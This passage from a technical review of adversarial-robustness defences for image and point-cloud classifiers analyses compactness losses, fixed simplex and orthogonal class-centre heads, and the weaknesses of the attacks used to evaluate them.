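The separation ratio is the distance from an embedding to the nearest wrong class mean divided by the distance to its own, averaged over images. Unlike the covariance, it does not depend on scale. The spread, measured as the square root of the covariance, fell by a factor of about 850,000, but the separation ratio rose by a factor of only 96. Most of the compression was therefore overall shrinkage, by a factor of very roughly 9,000. The 96-fold improvement is still far more than the other tested losses achieved. The best of these, supervised contrastive loss, which pulls together images of the same class and pushes apart the rest, reached a separation ratio of 11.2.

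The extra linear layer mattered. Applying the penalty directly to the encoder's original output gave a separation ratio of 28.1 on CIFAR-10 and only 6.3 on CIFAR-100, with large differences between runs. The small gain in accuracy is less certain, because the learning rate was selected by its results on the test set.

Sbailò and Ghiringhelli also argue that the collapse makes the network Lipschitz, because all embeddings lie close to the origin. But a function can stay within narrow bounds and still change abruptly, and an encoder that sends each class to its own point has to jump from one point to another somewhere. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli add that both the Lipschitz constant and the margin are proportional to the distance of the class points from the origin. If so, the distance cancels out of the guaranteed radius, and pulling the points closer to the origin does not increase that radius.

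Their evidence for robustness comes from a single attack, DeepFool. It needed a change of 0.586 times the length of the image to fool the collapsed network, compared with 0.013 times for the network trained without the penalty. DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the gap between logits by the size of the gap's gradient. In a collapsed class, the embedding may barely respond to small changes near a training image, so the gradient is tiny and the estimate can be much too large. DeepFool had already overestimated the robustness of Ranjan and colleagues' compact network. The 45-fold improvement is therefore weak evidence of robustness, although within-class collapse clearly took place.

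### Detecting each failure during training

The compactness loss cannot distinguish these outcomes, because it falls in all of them. The within-class covariance has the same weakness, except under runaway repulsion, where it can grow. Tracking the spread and the distance between class means separately gives a clearer picture:

| Outcome | Spread r | Distance D | r/D | Cross-entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
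| Trivial collapse | falls to 0 | falls to 0 | undefined at the end | log K or more | chance |
| Shrinkage | falls | falls equally | constant | rises unless the head grows | unchanged |
| Within-class collapse | falls to 0 | stays positive | falls to 0 | low | high |
| Runaway repulsion | grows | grows | roughly constant | flat or falling | unchanged |

In a trivial collapse, the class means converge while the cross-entropy returns to log K or never leaves it. An untrained network also starts near log K, so the loss alone is ambiguous in the first few epochs. Averages can hide a partial collapse. If two of ten classes merge and the network classifies the others perfectly, accuracy is still 90% and the average cross-entropy is only 0.14. The merger can be detected from the smallest distance between any two class means and the accuracy of each class.

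Shrinkage lowers the average length of the embeddings. If the head's weight vectors grow longer at the same time, the network is probably shifting scale from the embeddings to the weights. A simple check is to divide all embeddings by their average length before measuring their spread. Any tightening that then disappears was only a change of scale. Liu and colleagues made a related comparison for Dynamic Feature Aggregation by plotting the standard deviation of each class beside that of the whole embedding space. Both were lower than in an ordinary network, but the classes had tightened more than the whole space, which shrinkage alone cannot explain.

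A rise in the separation ratio confirms within-class collapse only if it occurs on test images as well as training images. Because the ratio is an average, it can still hide outliers. The dispersion that Nguyen and colleagues define captures these outliers when computed on test images.

A sign of runaway repulsion is that the distance between centres keeps growing after accuracy and r/D have levelled off. The total loss may become negative and continue to fall, which looks like progress on a training curve. Plotting the cross-entropy separately from the repulsion term shows whether the classifier is still improving.

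## Fixing the class centres before training

Trivial collapse can happen only if the class centres merge. A designer can prevent this by choosing distinct centres before training and never updating them. The encoder then has to map each image to the fixed centre of its class.

### The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss

Pang and colleagues use fixed centres in the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, which they motivate by sample density. For an image of class y it is

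L = ½ ‖z − μ_y‖²

For a single image, this is the same formula as centre loss, except that μ_y is now a constant and there is no cross-entropy term. Cross-entropy keeps falling as embeddings move outward, whereas the squared distance is lowest at the centre and rises if the embedding moves past it.

The network predicts the class with the nearest centre. Because all the centres have the same length s, they can also serve as the weight vectors of an ordinary head.

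### The simplex arrangement

The centres should be as far apart as possible. For vectors of equal length, a smaller inner product means a larger distance, so Pang and colleagues choose the centres that make the largest inner product as small as possible:

min over μ_1, …, μ_K of max_{i≠j} μ_i · μ_j

There is a limit to how small it can get, because the squared length of the sum of the centres cannot be negative:

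0 ≤ ‖Σ_k μ_k‖² = K s² + Σ_{i≠j} μ_i · μ_j

The last sum has K(K − 1) terms, so their average is at least −s²/(K − 1), and the largest term cannot be below the average. The best arrangement makes every inner product exactly −s²/(K − 1), and its centres add up to zero. This is the simplex arrangement: the ends of a line segment for two classes, an equilateral triangle for three, a regular tetrahedron for four. The squared distance between any two centres is

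‖μ_i − μ_j‖² = 2s² − 2 μ_i · μ_j = 2K s²/(K − 1)

With ten classes and s = 10, the squared distance between two centres is 222.2, which gives the distance of 14.9 in the earlier worked example. Adding classes reduces this distance only slightly, and it always stays above s√2, or 14.1. But K classes need embeddings with at least K − 1 dimensions.

The algorithm builds the centres one at a time, starting with (1, 0, 0, …). For each later centre, it sets the coordinates one by one so that the inner product with every earlier centre is −1/(K − 1), then chooses the next coordinate to give the centre length 1. For three classes, this gives (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). Finally, it multiplies every centre by s. Any rotation of the centres would work equally well, and their assignment to classes is arbitrary.

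*Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks* (Pang, Du and Zhu, 2018) introduced this arrangement. They assumed that the embeddings of each class form a round Gaussian cloud. The average distance from an embedding to the boundary with another class is then about half the distance between the two class means, and they proved that the simplex maximises the smallest of these average distances. Like the feature margin, these distances are between embeddings, not images. The 2018 method still trained with cross-entropy, using the fixed centres as the head.

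### What collapse now costs

Suppose the encoder gives every image the same embedding c. With ten equally common classes, the average loss is

(1/10) Σ_k ½ ‖c − μ_k‖² = ½ ‖c‖² + ½ s²

The term containing c · Σ_k μ_k vanishes because the centres add up to zero. The loss is smallest at c = 0, where it equals s²/2, or 50 for s = 10. A network that puts every image on its class centre has a loss of zero. Under centre loss, both networks would have a loss of zero.

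A partial collapse also raises the loss considerably. If two of the ten classes merge, their loss is lowest when they sit halfway between their centres. Each of their images then has a loss of 27.8, which raises the average over all ten classes by 5.6. With cross-entropy, the same merger raises the average by only 0.14.

Fixed centres also keep the embeddings from shrinking, since halving every embedding of a network with zero loss would raise the loss to 12.5. The loss also has no repulsion term that could grow without bound.

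Training can also escape from a collapsed state. Take a last layer z = A h + b in which A and b have fallen to zero. Under centre loss the gradient with respect to A is then zero, so A stays there. Under the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss it is

−Σ_i μ_{y_i} h_iᵀ

When the classes are the same size, this gradient vanishes only if the average activations h are the same for every class. As long as the earlier layers separate the classes even slightly, the gradient pulls their embeddings apart again.

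### Results on CIFAR-10

Centres of length 10 put the logits so far apart that a standard attack on cross-entropy has almost no gradient to follow. Pang and colleagues therefore gave PGD new objectives. The untargeted version pushes the embedding away from its class centre, and the targeted version pulls it toward the centre of a chosen wrong class.

The table gives accuracies in per cent for a 32-layer residual network under a 50-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. The third row shows the 2018 method.

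| Centres | Loss | Clean | Targeted PGD | Untargeted PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cross-entropy | 92.9 | 1 or less | 3.6 |
| Learned | Cross-entropy and centre loss | 92.8 | 1 or less | 4.3 |
| Fixed simplex | Cross-entropy | 92.4 | 1 or less | 9.7 |
| Fixed random | Squared distance | 92.3 | 20.9 | 18.4 |
| Fixed simplex | Squared distance | 92.7 | 26.6 | 24.8 |

The paper reports that the new loss raised accuracy under attack from 4.3% to 24.8% while barely lowering clean accuracy. Pang and colleagues checked that 100 and 200 attack steps gave about the same result as 50. Under ten steps of SPSA, a black-box attack, accuracy fell from 57% to 37% as the number of samples per gradient estimate rose from 128 to 8,192. Accuracy under ten steps of white-box PGD was similar, at 36%, which they took as evidence against gradient masking.

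However, both attacks maximise the same poor objective. Moving an embedding from μ_y straight outward to 2μ_y raises the loss from 0 to 50 without changing the prediction, while moving it to the nearest boundary raises the loss to only 27.8. Maximising the loss may therefore move the embedding in a harmless direction, and taking more steps or estimating the gradient more accurately does not correct that.

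The paper's Carlini-Wagner results also suggest that PGD missed many adversarial examples. The Carlini-Wagner attack used a better objective, the difference between the distances to the true centre and to the nearest wrong one. It fooled the network with an average Euclidean change of 0.17, compared with 0.07 for an ordinarily trained network. Spread evenly over the image, a change of 0.17 is less than one brightness step per pixel value, while PGD was allowed eight. Stronger attacks later broke the network.

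### Which ingredient matters

Random centres of length 10 reach 18.4%, compared with 4.3% for centre loss and 24.8% for simplex centres, so they keep about two thirds of the gain. Optimal spacing therefore seems to matter less than having fixed targets and a loss that pulls embeddings straight to them. Fixed targets alone are not enough, since the 2018 method uses the same simplex centres but trains with cross-entropy, and targeted PGD cuts its accuracy to 1% or less.

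The random-centre test is weak evidence about spacing, though, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles. A typical pair of random centres is about 14.1 apart, only 5% closer than in the simplex. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026) show in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* that subtracting the average from any set of equally long orthogonal vectors gives a simplex. Random centres therefore roughly form a shifted simplex with some pairs too close together. A proper test of spacing would put some centres much closer to each other.

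Massion and colleagues also prove that every class shrinks to a single point at the training optimum, whichever target vectors represent the classes. They assume that the embeddings are free variables, trained together with a linear head on squared error plus small penalties on the size of both.

When class centres have equal length, as in the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, a head that scores classes by distance makes the same predictions from a given embedding as one that uses inner products. Any difference in robustness between the two must therefore come from training, or from how hard the network is to attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports that an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network withstands small perturbations much better with a distance-based head than with the usual inner products. It attributes this to distances changing by a smaller percentage than inner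 products for a given change in the embedding, but a prediction changes when one class's score overtakes another's, and percentages do not determine when that happens.

### Simplex heads after neural collapse

Interest in the simplex grew after *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reported that ordinary networks approach it by themselves. If training continues long after the network fits every training image, each class's embeddings gather at their mean, and the class means, once centred, form a simplex. The paper also proves that the simplex is the best arrangement against small random noise in the embeddings. This does not prove robustness to adversarial examples, because an attacker's changes are not random.

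If training ends at a simplex, fixing the head to one should do little harm. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) found the same clean accuracy with a fixed simplex head as with a learned one on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, the simplex's orientation can affect training speed. In *Guiding Neural Collapse* (2024), networks with a head fixed to one orientation converged more slowly on ImageNet than networks steered toward the simplex nearest to their current embeddings.

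Recent defences differ in whether they fix the centres and where they put them. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* returns to learned centres, but uses the same vector for a class's centre and its head weight. *CCAR* (2026) replaces the simplex with a block structure that keeps information from spreading over all dimensions.

### 3D-ANC

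The most developed recent defence with a simplex head is for point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space. In *3D-ANC*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) found two difficulties with applying a fixed simplex to such data. Classes differ greatly in size. ModelNet40, a standard collection of 40 kinds of object, has about 900 chairs but fewer than a tenth as many bowls. Some classes also have nearly the same shape, such as desks and tables, or night stands and dressers.

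Their method starts with a simplex head and a loss that pulls the logit of the true class toward M, the largest value it can reach under set limits on the lengths of the embedding and the weight vector:

(w_y · z − M)² / (2M)

This loss is zero only when the embedding has full length and points exactly along its class's weight vector. Collapse again leads to a high loss. If the classes are the same size, a constant embedding has an average loss of at least M/2, because the weight vectors add up to zero.

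Two additions adapt the method to uneven and similar classes:

- The head can rotate during training. All its vectors turn together, so the angles between them stay the same, but the whole arrangement can settle into an orientation that suits the data.
- After ten of the 60 epochs, a second loss turns each embedding toward its class's current mean and away from the mean of the nearest wrong class. For a desk, that will often be the table class.

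Neither addition allows similar classes to be closer together than dissimilar ones. The weight vector for "desk" is still as far from the one for "table" as from the one for "chair", and the second loss pushes hardest where the classes are hardest for the encoder to separate.

Huang and colleagues tested three architectures on ModelNet40. The table gives their average accuracy in per cent, first over five attacks that move, add or delete points, and then over four designed to preserve the object's shape.

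| Network | Training | Clean | Five attacks | Shape-preserving attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | Ordinary | 86.2 | 39.5 | 24.7 |
| PointNet | 3D-ANC | 87.1 | 78.8 | 63.6 |
| DGCNN | Ordinary | 88.9 | 27.2 | 22.5 |
| DGCNN | 3D-ANC | 90.9 | 80.9 | 54.8 |
| PCT | Ordinary | 89.6 | 47.5 | 32.3 |
| PCT | 3D-ANC | 91.0 | 77.3 | 56.8 |

The best of seven other defences averaged 46.9% accuracy on DGCNN under the five attacks, 34 points below 3D-ANC. Most of the gain comes from the simplex head and its loss, which alone add 38.1 points on PointNet, compared with 39.3 for the complete method. The adaptations do more for clean accuracy, which on DGCNN falls by 2.2 points with the simplex head alone but rises by 2.0 with the complete method.

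These results probably overstate the robustness. Huang and colleagues report no attack designed for their defence, such as one that pulls the embedding toward another class's weight vector. Several of their attacks add a distance penalty with a fixed weight to a loss on the logits, so a defence that changes the scale of the logits also changes the attack's strength. Huang and colleagues also filter out stray points before classification, although the filter alone raises DGCNN's average accuracy only from 27.2% to 31.4%. Accuracy varies widely between attacks. The DGCNN version reaches 84.3% under one gradient attack but 28.4% under a shape-preserving one, where a competing defence that trains on mixed objects reaches 41.9%.

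Huang and colleagues attribute the gains to better-separated clusters, which they measure with the silhouette coefficient. For one object, let a be its average distance to others of its class and b its average distance to the nearest other class. The coefficient is (b − a)/max(a, b), averaged over all objects. It runs from −1 to 1 and does not depend on scale. Across PointNet models trained in different ways, higher coefficients accompanied higher accuracy under attack. But the ordinary network and the other defences all average between 25% and 48% accuracy under the five attacks, so the trend depends heavily on 3D-ANC. The models also differ in many ways besides their clusters.

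### When classes are naturally alike

Equally spaced centres put cats as far from dogs as from trucks. When the encoder cannot tell two classes apart, a squared-distance loss is lowest at the average of their centres, weighted by how likely each class is. An image that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog therefore lands halfway between the two centres, on the decision boundary.

Equal spacing can also weaken the guarantee for classes that are easy to separate. Suppose the closest images of classes A and B are 1 unit apart, and class C is at least 10 units from both. If all three centres are D apart and the clusters are tight, the encoder's Lipschitz constant must be at least D because of A and B. The guaranteed input radius for C is then at most (D/2)/D = 0.5. With centres spaced in proportion to the images, the constant could be as low as 1 and the radius for C as high as 5. If the encoder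 is steep only between A and B, the true safe radius for C is larger than the guaranteed one.

The measured losses in clean accuracy are modest but uneven. On CIFAR-100, where many classes are similar, the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points with a 32-layer network and by 1.6 points with a 110-layer one. On ShapeNet, a larger collection of 3D objects, 3D-ANC lowered PointNet's clean accuracy from 78.6% to 74.1% but raised DGCNN's by 1.5 points. Even with the extra push between neighbours, 3D-ANC only partly separated the most similar ModelNet40 classes. Huang and colleagues note that people might also struggle to tell a desk from a table in these data.

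Pang and colleagues foresaw the problem and proposed two variants, which they left untested. The first ties a learned centre μ_y to the preset one, μ*_y, with a spring:

½ ‖z − μ_y‖² + (1/(2α)) ‖μ_y − μ*_y‖²

A larger α lets the centres move more freely. This brings back some of the risk of collapse, because the lowest loss a constant embedding can reach falls from 50 to 50/(1 + α). When α is very large, the method becomes centre loss again.

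Their other variant uses the class hierarchy. CIFAR-100 has 20 groups of five related classes, so they would place 20 group centres in a large simplex and five class centres in a small simplex around each. With lengths of 10 and 1, the group centres would be about 14.5 apart, but the class centres within a group would be only 1.6 apart. The nearest boundary would then be much closer for an attacker who will accept any wrong class, unless the encoder is also much less sensitive to the differences within a group. *Hier-COS* (2025), which builds embeddings around class hierarchies, raises a similar concern that in earlier methods the angles between similar classes can become very small when there are many fine-grained classes.

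## Orthogonal classifiers

The vectors of a simplex are slightly more than 90 degrees apart. Some defences instead use weight vectors exactly 90 degrees apart. Xu and colleagues chose them because a simple rule produces them without any zero entries, and Liu and colleagues chose them to keep the aggregation loss from collapsing the features. Neither reason is fully convincing. An orthogonal head requires almost the same of the encoder as a simplex head does, and its protection against collapse seems to come mainly from frozen weights rather than right angles.

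### The doubling rule

Xu and colleagues build a square matrix and use its columns as weight vectors. The matrix starts as a single number. Each step puts four copies of the current matrix M into a square and flips the signs of the upper right copy:

```
M  −M
M   M
```

After T steps the matrix has P = 2^T rows, where P is the number of dimensions of the embedding. To give every column the length s, the starting number has to be s/√P. For P = 4 and s = 10 this is 5, and the first step gives

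```
5  −5
5   5
```

The second step gives

```
5  −5  −5   5
5   5  −5  −5
5  −5   5  −5
5   5   5   5
```

Each column has length √(4 · 25) = 10. The inner product of the second and third columns is 25 − 25 − 25 + 25 = 0, and the inner products of the other pairs are also 0.

The rule keeps the columns orthogonal at every size. Each column in the left half of the new matrix is an old column a stacked on itself, (a, a), and each column in the right half has the form (−b, b), where b is also an old column. The inner product of (a, a) and (−b, b) is −a · b + a · b = 0, even when a and b are the same column. Two different columns from the same half have inner product 2 a · b, which is zero because the old columns are orthogonal.

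A network with K classes uses the first K columns of the matrix. For CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues use embeddings of 64 numbers, so they double the matrix six times and keep the first ten columns, whose entries are 1.25 and −1.25.

Apart from their scale, these are Hadamard matrices, which have orthogonal rows and entries of 1 and −1. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018) had already used one as a frozen head in *Fix your classifier* to save memory and computation. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations* (2026) calls the doubling rule Sylvester's construction and uses the columns as class codes to detect attacks. Any two codes differ in exactly half of their entries, which is equivalent to being orthogonal when the entries are 1 and −1.

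With the head frozen, Xu and colleagues train the encoder on ‖z − w_y‖²/P, without cross-entropy. Because ReLU outputs only positive signals, they replace it with PReLU, which also lets negative values through at a reduced size. A 32-layer residual network trained this way classifies 92.62% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.27% for ordinary training. Its accuracy falls to zero under AutoAttack, so they also offer a version trained on attacked images.

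### Orthogonal or simplex

The two arrangements compare as follows for ten classes and weight vectors of length 10. The collapse loss is the lowest average of ½‖z − w_y‖² that a network can reach by giving every image the same embedding.

| | Orthogonal | Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between two weight vectors | 90° | 96.4° |
| Squared distance | 200 | 222.2 |
| Distance | 14.1 | 14.9 |
| Feature margin at a class centre | 7.07 | 7.45 |
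| Collapse loss | 45 | 50 |
| Dimensions needed | 10 | 9 |

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the simplex is better spaced, but call the difference negligible when there are many classes. With 100 classes, the squared distance is 202 for the simplex and 200 for the orthogonal arrangement.

The two heads are even closer than the table suggests. Let w̄ be the average of the ten orthogonal weight vectors. Subtracting it from each of them gives a simplex, as Massion and colleagues noted, with vectors of length √90, or 9.49. The logits of the orthogonal head are

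w_k · z = (w_k − w̄) · z + w̄ · z

The last term is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect the softmax probabilities. The orthogonal head therefore gives the same predictions and probabilities for any embedding as a simplex head whose vectors are 5% shorter.

The same holds for the squared-distance loss. An encoder with trainable biases in its last layer can shift all its embeddings by w̄, and the loss of Xu and colleagues then equals the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss with centres of length 9.49, up to a constant factor. The clean accuracies are consistent with this, as Pang and colleagues report 92.7% for their loss on a network of the same depth, 0.1 percentage points from the orthogonal result. If the two defences differ much in robustness, the cause is probably the training setup or the attack, since the geometry is practically the same.

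### Structural redundancy

Xu and colleagues also object to where the zeros fall in the simplex of Pang and colleagues. The first centre has one non-zero coordinate, the second has two, and so on, so the centres form a triangular matrix. With ten classes and embeddings of 64 numbers, 55 coordinates are zero in every weight vector, so those coordinates of the embedding don't affect the head's output. Xu and colleagues call this structural redundancy and argue that it can lead to underfitting, meaning that the network does poorly even on its training images.

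They test this with a deliberately small experiment, training a linear encoder for ten epochs on the first 2,000 MNIST training images, each shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels. They use either a triangular or a dense head and vary the size of the embedding. As the embedding grows, accuracy stays flat with the triangular head but rises on both training and test images with the dense head.

The rise is hard to attribute to the absence of zeros. A linear encoder followed by a linear head is still a linear classifier, which here computes ten scores from 16 numbers using a 10-by-16 matrix. Once the embedding has ten dimensions, either head can produce every prediction such a matrix allows, so larger embeddings allow no new ones. The flat curve, which Xu and colleagues consider abnormal, is therefore expected. The rise may instead depend on how quickly the network learns during its ten epochs.

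Filling in the zeros also does not make the head use more of the embedding. Ten weight vectors span at most ten dimensions, so any linear head for ten classes ignores at least 54 of the 64 directions. Most of these directions lie along single coordinates in the triangular head, where they are easy to see, but are combinations of coordinates in the dense head. The doubling rule also adds redundancy. The first ten columns of the 64-row matrix consist of a block of 16 rows repeated four times, so the 1st, 17th, 33rd and 49th coordinates, for example, have the same target for every class, and the loss trains the encoder to compute the same 16 numbers four times.

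In general, a rotation can turn a set of vectors into any other set with the same lengths and angles, and an encoder that ends in a linear layer can absorb the rotation into that layer's weights. The position of the zeros therefore matters only if a later operation treats each coordinate separately, as ReLU does.

In *Fixed Non-Negative Orthogonal Classifier*, Kim and Kim (2024) use an encoder that ends in ReLU, so they choose orthogonal weight vectors without negative entries. Two such vectors are orthogonal only if no coordinate is positive in both, so each coordinate serves at most one class. This makes the head mostly zeros, unlike the dense design. According to Kim and Kim, this sparsity reduces interference between classes when a network learns new ones over time.

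### The head of Dynamic Feature Aggregation

As a safeguard against trivial collapse, Liu and colleagues use a head without constants whose logits are cosines:

s_k = w_k · z / (‖w_k‖ ‖z‖)

They initialise the weight vectors to be orthogonal and then freeze them because, they say, training with both constraints at once might cause sharp gradient updates.

The printed condition for orthogonality is too weak. It requires the product of w_k · w_l over all pairs of classes to be zero, which is true if even one pair is orthogonal. With ten classes, nine could share a single weight vector, and the condition would still hold if the tenth were orthogonal to it. Liu and colleagues clearly mean that w_k · w_l = 0 for every pair, and the calculations below assume this.

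Collapse costs little under this head, because even a perfect ten-class classifier has a cross-entropy of about 1.42, against 2.30 for a collapsed one. To derive the 1.42, let θ be the angle between an embedding and the weight vector of its class. The squares of the ten cosines add up to at most 1, because the weight vectors are orthogonal. The true class scores cos θ. The loss is lowest when the nine wrong classes share the remainder equally, with a score of −(sin θ)/3 each. The lead of the true class is then

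cos θ + (sin θ)/3 ≤ √(1 + 1/9) ≈ 1.054

and the lowest possible cross-entropy is

log(1 + 9 · e^(−1.054)) = log 4.137 ≈ 1.42

Even a perfect network would give the true class a probability of only 24%. A separated network whose aggregation loss exceeds the gap of 0.88 would have a higher total loss than a collapsed one. With 100 classes, the cross-entropy is 3.62 for the perfect network and 4.61 for the collapsed one, and the gap approaches 1 as the number of classes grows.

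An ordinary head has a gap of up to 2.30, since its cross-entropy can get arbitrarily close to zero. The cosine head could match this with a temperature, a factor that multiplies the cosines before the softmax. A factor of 10 lowers the best possible loss to about 0.0002. Liu and colleagues do not give such a factor.

Other methods that use cosines usually include a scale factor. Hoffer and colleagues found that bounded scores cause convergence problems, so they let the network learn the factor, which grew roughly logarithmically during training. *CosFace* (2018), a face recognition method, derives a minimum factor that increases with the number of classes. The survey *Deep Face Recognition* (2018) reports that normalising embeddings and weights to length 1 leaves the softmax loss stuck at a very high value. But a high loss doesn't always mean low accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Hoffer and colleagues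 got about the same validation accuracy with a fixed factor of 1 as with a learned one, and Dynamic Feature Aggregation classifies 96.8% of clean images correctly.

The squared-distance loss of Xu and colleagues penalises shrinkage of the embeddings, but the cosine head does not, because cosines do not depend on an embedding's length.

The correct class's score leads the others by the most when the embedding is at θ = 18.4° from its class's weight vector, tilted away from all the wrong classes at once. The ten best embeddings form a simplex, so cross-entropy pushes the classes more than 90° apart even when the head is orthogonal. Kim and Kim started from this mismatch. They prove that, if embeddings can move freely and the scores for wrong classes cannot become negative, each class converges to the direction of its own weight vector.

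Wang argues that embeddings nearly orthogonal to most class vectors are easy to perturb, and an orthogonal head is designed to produce such embeddings. A cosine does change fastest near 90 degrees. If an embedding aligned with its own class's weight vector turns 5 degrees toward a wrong class's, the wrong score rises from 0 to 0.087, while the right one drops only from 1 to 0.996. But the prediction doesn't change until the two scores meet at 45 degrees. In a simplex they meet at 48.2 degrees, so the attacker has to turn the embedding almost as far with an orthogonal head as with a simplex.

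### What the ablation tests

Liu and colleagues added the head to mixup and to manifold mixup, without the aggregation loss. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, under the same attacks as in their main results. CW is the Carlini-Wagner attack.

| Training | FGSM | PGD-8 | PGD-16 | CW, c = 0.01 | CW, c = 0.05 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 60.17 | 3.97 | 1.16 | 30.32 | 2.36 | 19.60 |
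| Mixup with the head | 44.80 | 3.99 | 2.66 | 71.12 | 49.48 | 34.41 |
| Manifold mixup | 59.32 | 7.97 | 2.97 | 51.47 | 11.12 | 26.57 |
| Manifold mixup with the head | 38.76 | 5.77 | 4.38 | 69.08 | 53.98 | 34.39 |
| Full method | 74.18 | 32.12 | 22.12 | 81.39 | 74.72 | 56.91 |

With mixup, the head raises the average from 19.6% to 34.4%, but accuracy under PGD-8 stays at 4.0%. The whole gain comes from the two Carlini-Wagner columns, where small logits probably weaken the attack. Over the other three attacks, the average falls from 21.8% to 17.2% with mixup and from 23.4% to 16.3% with manifold mixup. There is therefore no sign that the head alone makes the network more robust. Accuracy under PGD rises only with the aggregation loss, and Liu and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

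The head was meant to prevent collapse, but the ablation doesn't test whether it does, because no run combines the aggregation loss with an ordinary learned head. An ordinary head might have been enough, since it penalises collapse more heavily than the printed cosine head does. Training one with the aggregation loss and tracking the distances between class means would show whether it prevents collapse.

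### One line per class

Liu and colleagues took the idea for their head from a method for detecting out-of-distribution images. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Union of 1-Dimensional Subspaces*, Zaeemzadeh, Bisagno and colleagues (2021) aim to place the embeddings of each class on a single line through the origin. They use frozen orthonormal weight vectors and apply the softmax to the absolute value of each cosine, also without a temperature. The embeddings z and −z therefore get the same scores, so a class can lie on both sides of the origin. Wrong classes can no longer score below zero, so the correct class can lead by at most 1, and the lowest possible cross-entropy for ten classes is 1.46.

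After training, the method computes the main direction of each class's embeddings, the first singular vector. A new image counts as out-of-distribution if its embedding makes too large an angle with every one of these directions. To make the decision more reliable, the method repeats the measurement with 50 slightly different samples of the network's weights. The embeddings are very compact, with about 98% of CIFAR-10 images lying within 2 degrees of the nearest class direction.

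Zaeemzadeh and colleagues argue that a random vector in a high-dimensional space has probability zero of landing exactly on one of a few lines. This reasoning is sound for photographs of unfamiliar things, which nobody has chosen with the network in mind. It fails against an attacker, who searches for an image whose embedding lands near the wrong line. The detector would classify such an image as normal.

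### Freezing, equal length and orthogonality

Of the several ingredients in these heads, freezing the weights seems to be the one that protects against collapse. If all images have the same embedding and all classes get the same score, the cross-entropy still pulls the embeddings of class y in the direction of w_y − w̄, so training can usually separate the classes again, as with the fixed centres of Pang and colleagues. In a learned head, the weight vectors can shrink or merge, which removes this pull. Freezing them prevents this, whether or not they are orthogonal.

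Freezing the head reduces accuracy in image classification only slightly, if at all. Hoffer and colleagues compared learned and frozen heads on five image networks. With frozen heads, accuracy ranged from 0.5 points lower to 0.1 points higher. The largest loss was in a small network whose head held more than half of the weights. On CIFAR-10, the frozen version had a clearly higher training error but the same validation accuracy. The earlier layers evidently learn what the head would otherwise learn. Pernici, Bruni and colleagues (2021), in *Regular Polytope Networks*, trained a network with two-dimensional embeddings on MNIST and found that the embeddings followed the frozen vectors from the start of training, whereas the vectors of a learned head kept changing direction.

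Equal length needs no separate step in a cosine head, which divides by the length of each weight vector anyway.

Orthogonality is the hardest of the three to credit with anything. Zaeemzadeh and colleagues come closest to isolating it, though only for detection. Their measure is the probability that the detector ranks a random out-of-distribution image as more unusual than a random CIFAR-10 image:

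| Head | Single network (%) | With sampled weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| Absolute cosines | 95.6 | 96.8 |
| Absolute cosines, orthogonal and frozen | 95.9 | 98.5 |

The last step adds 0.3 points for a single network and 1.7 points with sampled weights, but it introduces orthogonality and freezing together. Classification accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.4% with absolute cosines, and the last step did not change it further.

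A frozen head with random directions would be the natural control for an orthogonal classifier, and it might do nearly as well. Liu and colleagues use a wide residual network with 640-dimensional embeddings, where two random directions are typically within 2 or 3 degrees of a right angle. Pang and colleagues' random centres achieved about two thirds of the gain of their simplex.

### Orthogonal features instead of orthogonal weights

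Ranasinghe, Naseer and colleagues (2021), in *Orthogonal Projection Loss*, leave the head free to learn and put the right angles into the embeddings. In each mini-batch they compute two averages. The first, S, is the average cosine between embeddings of the same class, and the second, D, is the average cosine between embeddings of different classes. The loss is

(1 − S) + |D|

and they add it to the cross-entropy with an adjustable weight. It reaches zero when each class points in a single direction and the directions are orthogonal. If all images have the same embedding, both S and D are 1 and the loss is 1, so trivial collapse is not a solution. Since cosines ignore length, the loss also gives the network no reason to shrink its embeddings.

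The formula has the same kind of flaw as the product condition of Liu and colleagues, because it averages the cosines before taking the absolute value. Suppose classes A and B point in the same direction and class C is 120 degrees from both. The three cosines are 1, −½ and −½, which average to zero, so the loss is zero although A and B have merged. The pseudocode in the same paper takes the absolute value of each cosine before averaging, which gives ⅔ here, so the merger is penalised.

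Ranasinghe and colleagues prefer 90 degrees to the largest possible angle because the largest angle changes with the number of classes in the mini-batch. It is 180 degrees for two classes, 120 for three and 96 for ten, whereas 90 degrees is a suitable target for every batch. They also think that pushing classes beyond 90 degrees wastes effort on classes that the network already separates well.

The loss slightly raises accuracy on clean images, from 72.4% to 73.5% for a 56-layer network on CIFAR-100 and from 76.2% to 77.0% for a 50-layer network on ImageNet. For robustness, Ranasinghe and colleagues add it to three existing kinds of adversarial training: the standard one, one that starts from a pretrained network, and MART, which adds a surrogate loss to the cross-entropy. The table gives accuracies in per cent under AutoAttack.

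| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | With the loss | CIFAR-100 | With the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.04 | 49.15 | 20.60 | 23.01 |
| Pretrained | 54.92 | 55.73 | 28.42 | 30.05 |
| MART | 54.10 | 56.23 | 23.40 | 25.74 |

Because the evaluation used AutoAttack, this is better evidence than most results for compactness losses, and the gain appears in all six comparisons. The largest gain, 5.1 points, is the least certain. Its baseline has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy, exactly what Croce and Hein measured for the network that Mądry and colleagues had published. Ranasinghe and colleagues therefore seem to have compared a newly trained network with an old one, so the gain would include the effect of any other change in the training. The other five gains are between 0.8 and 2.4 points.

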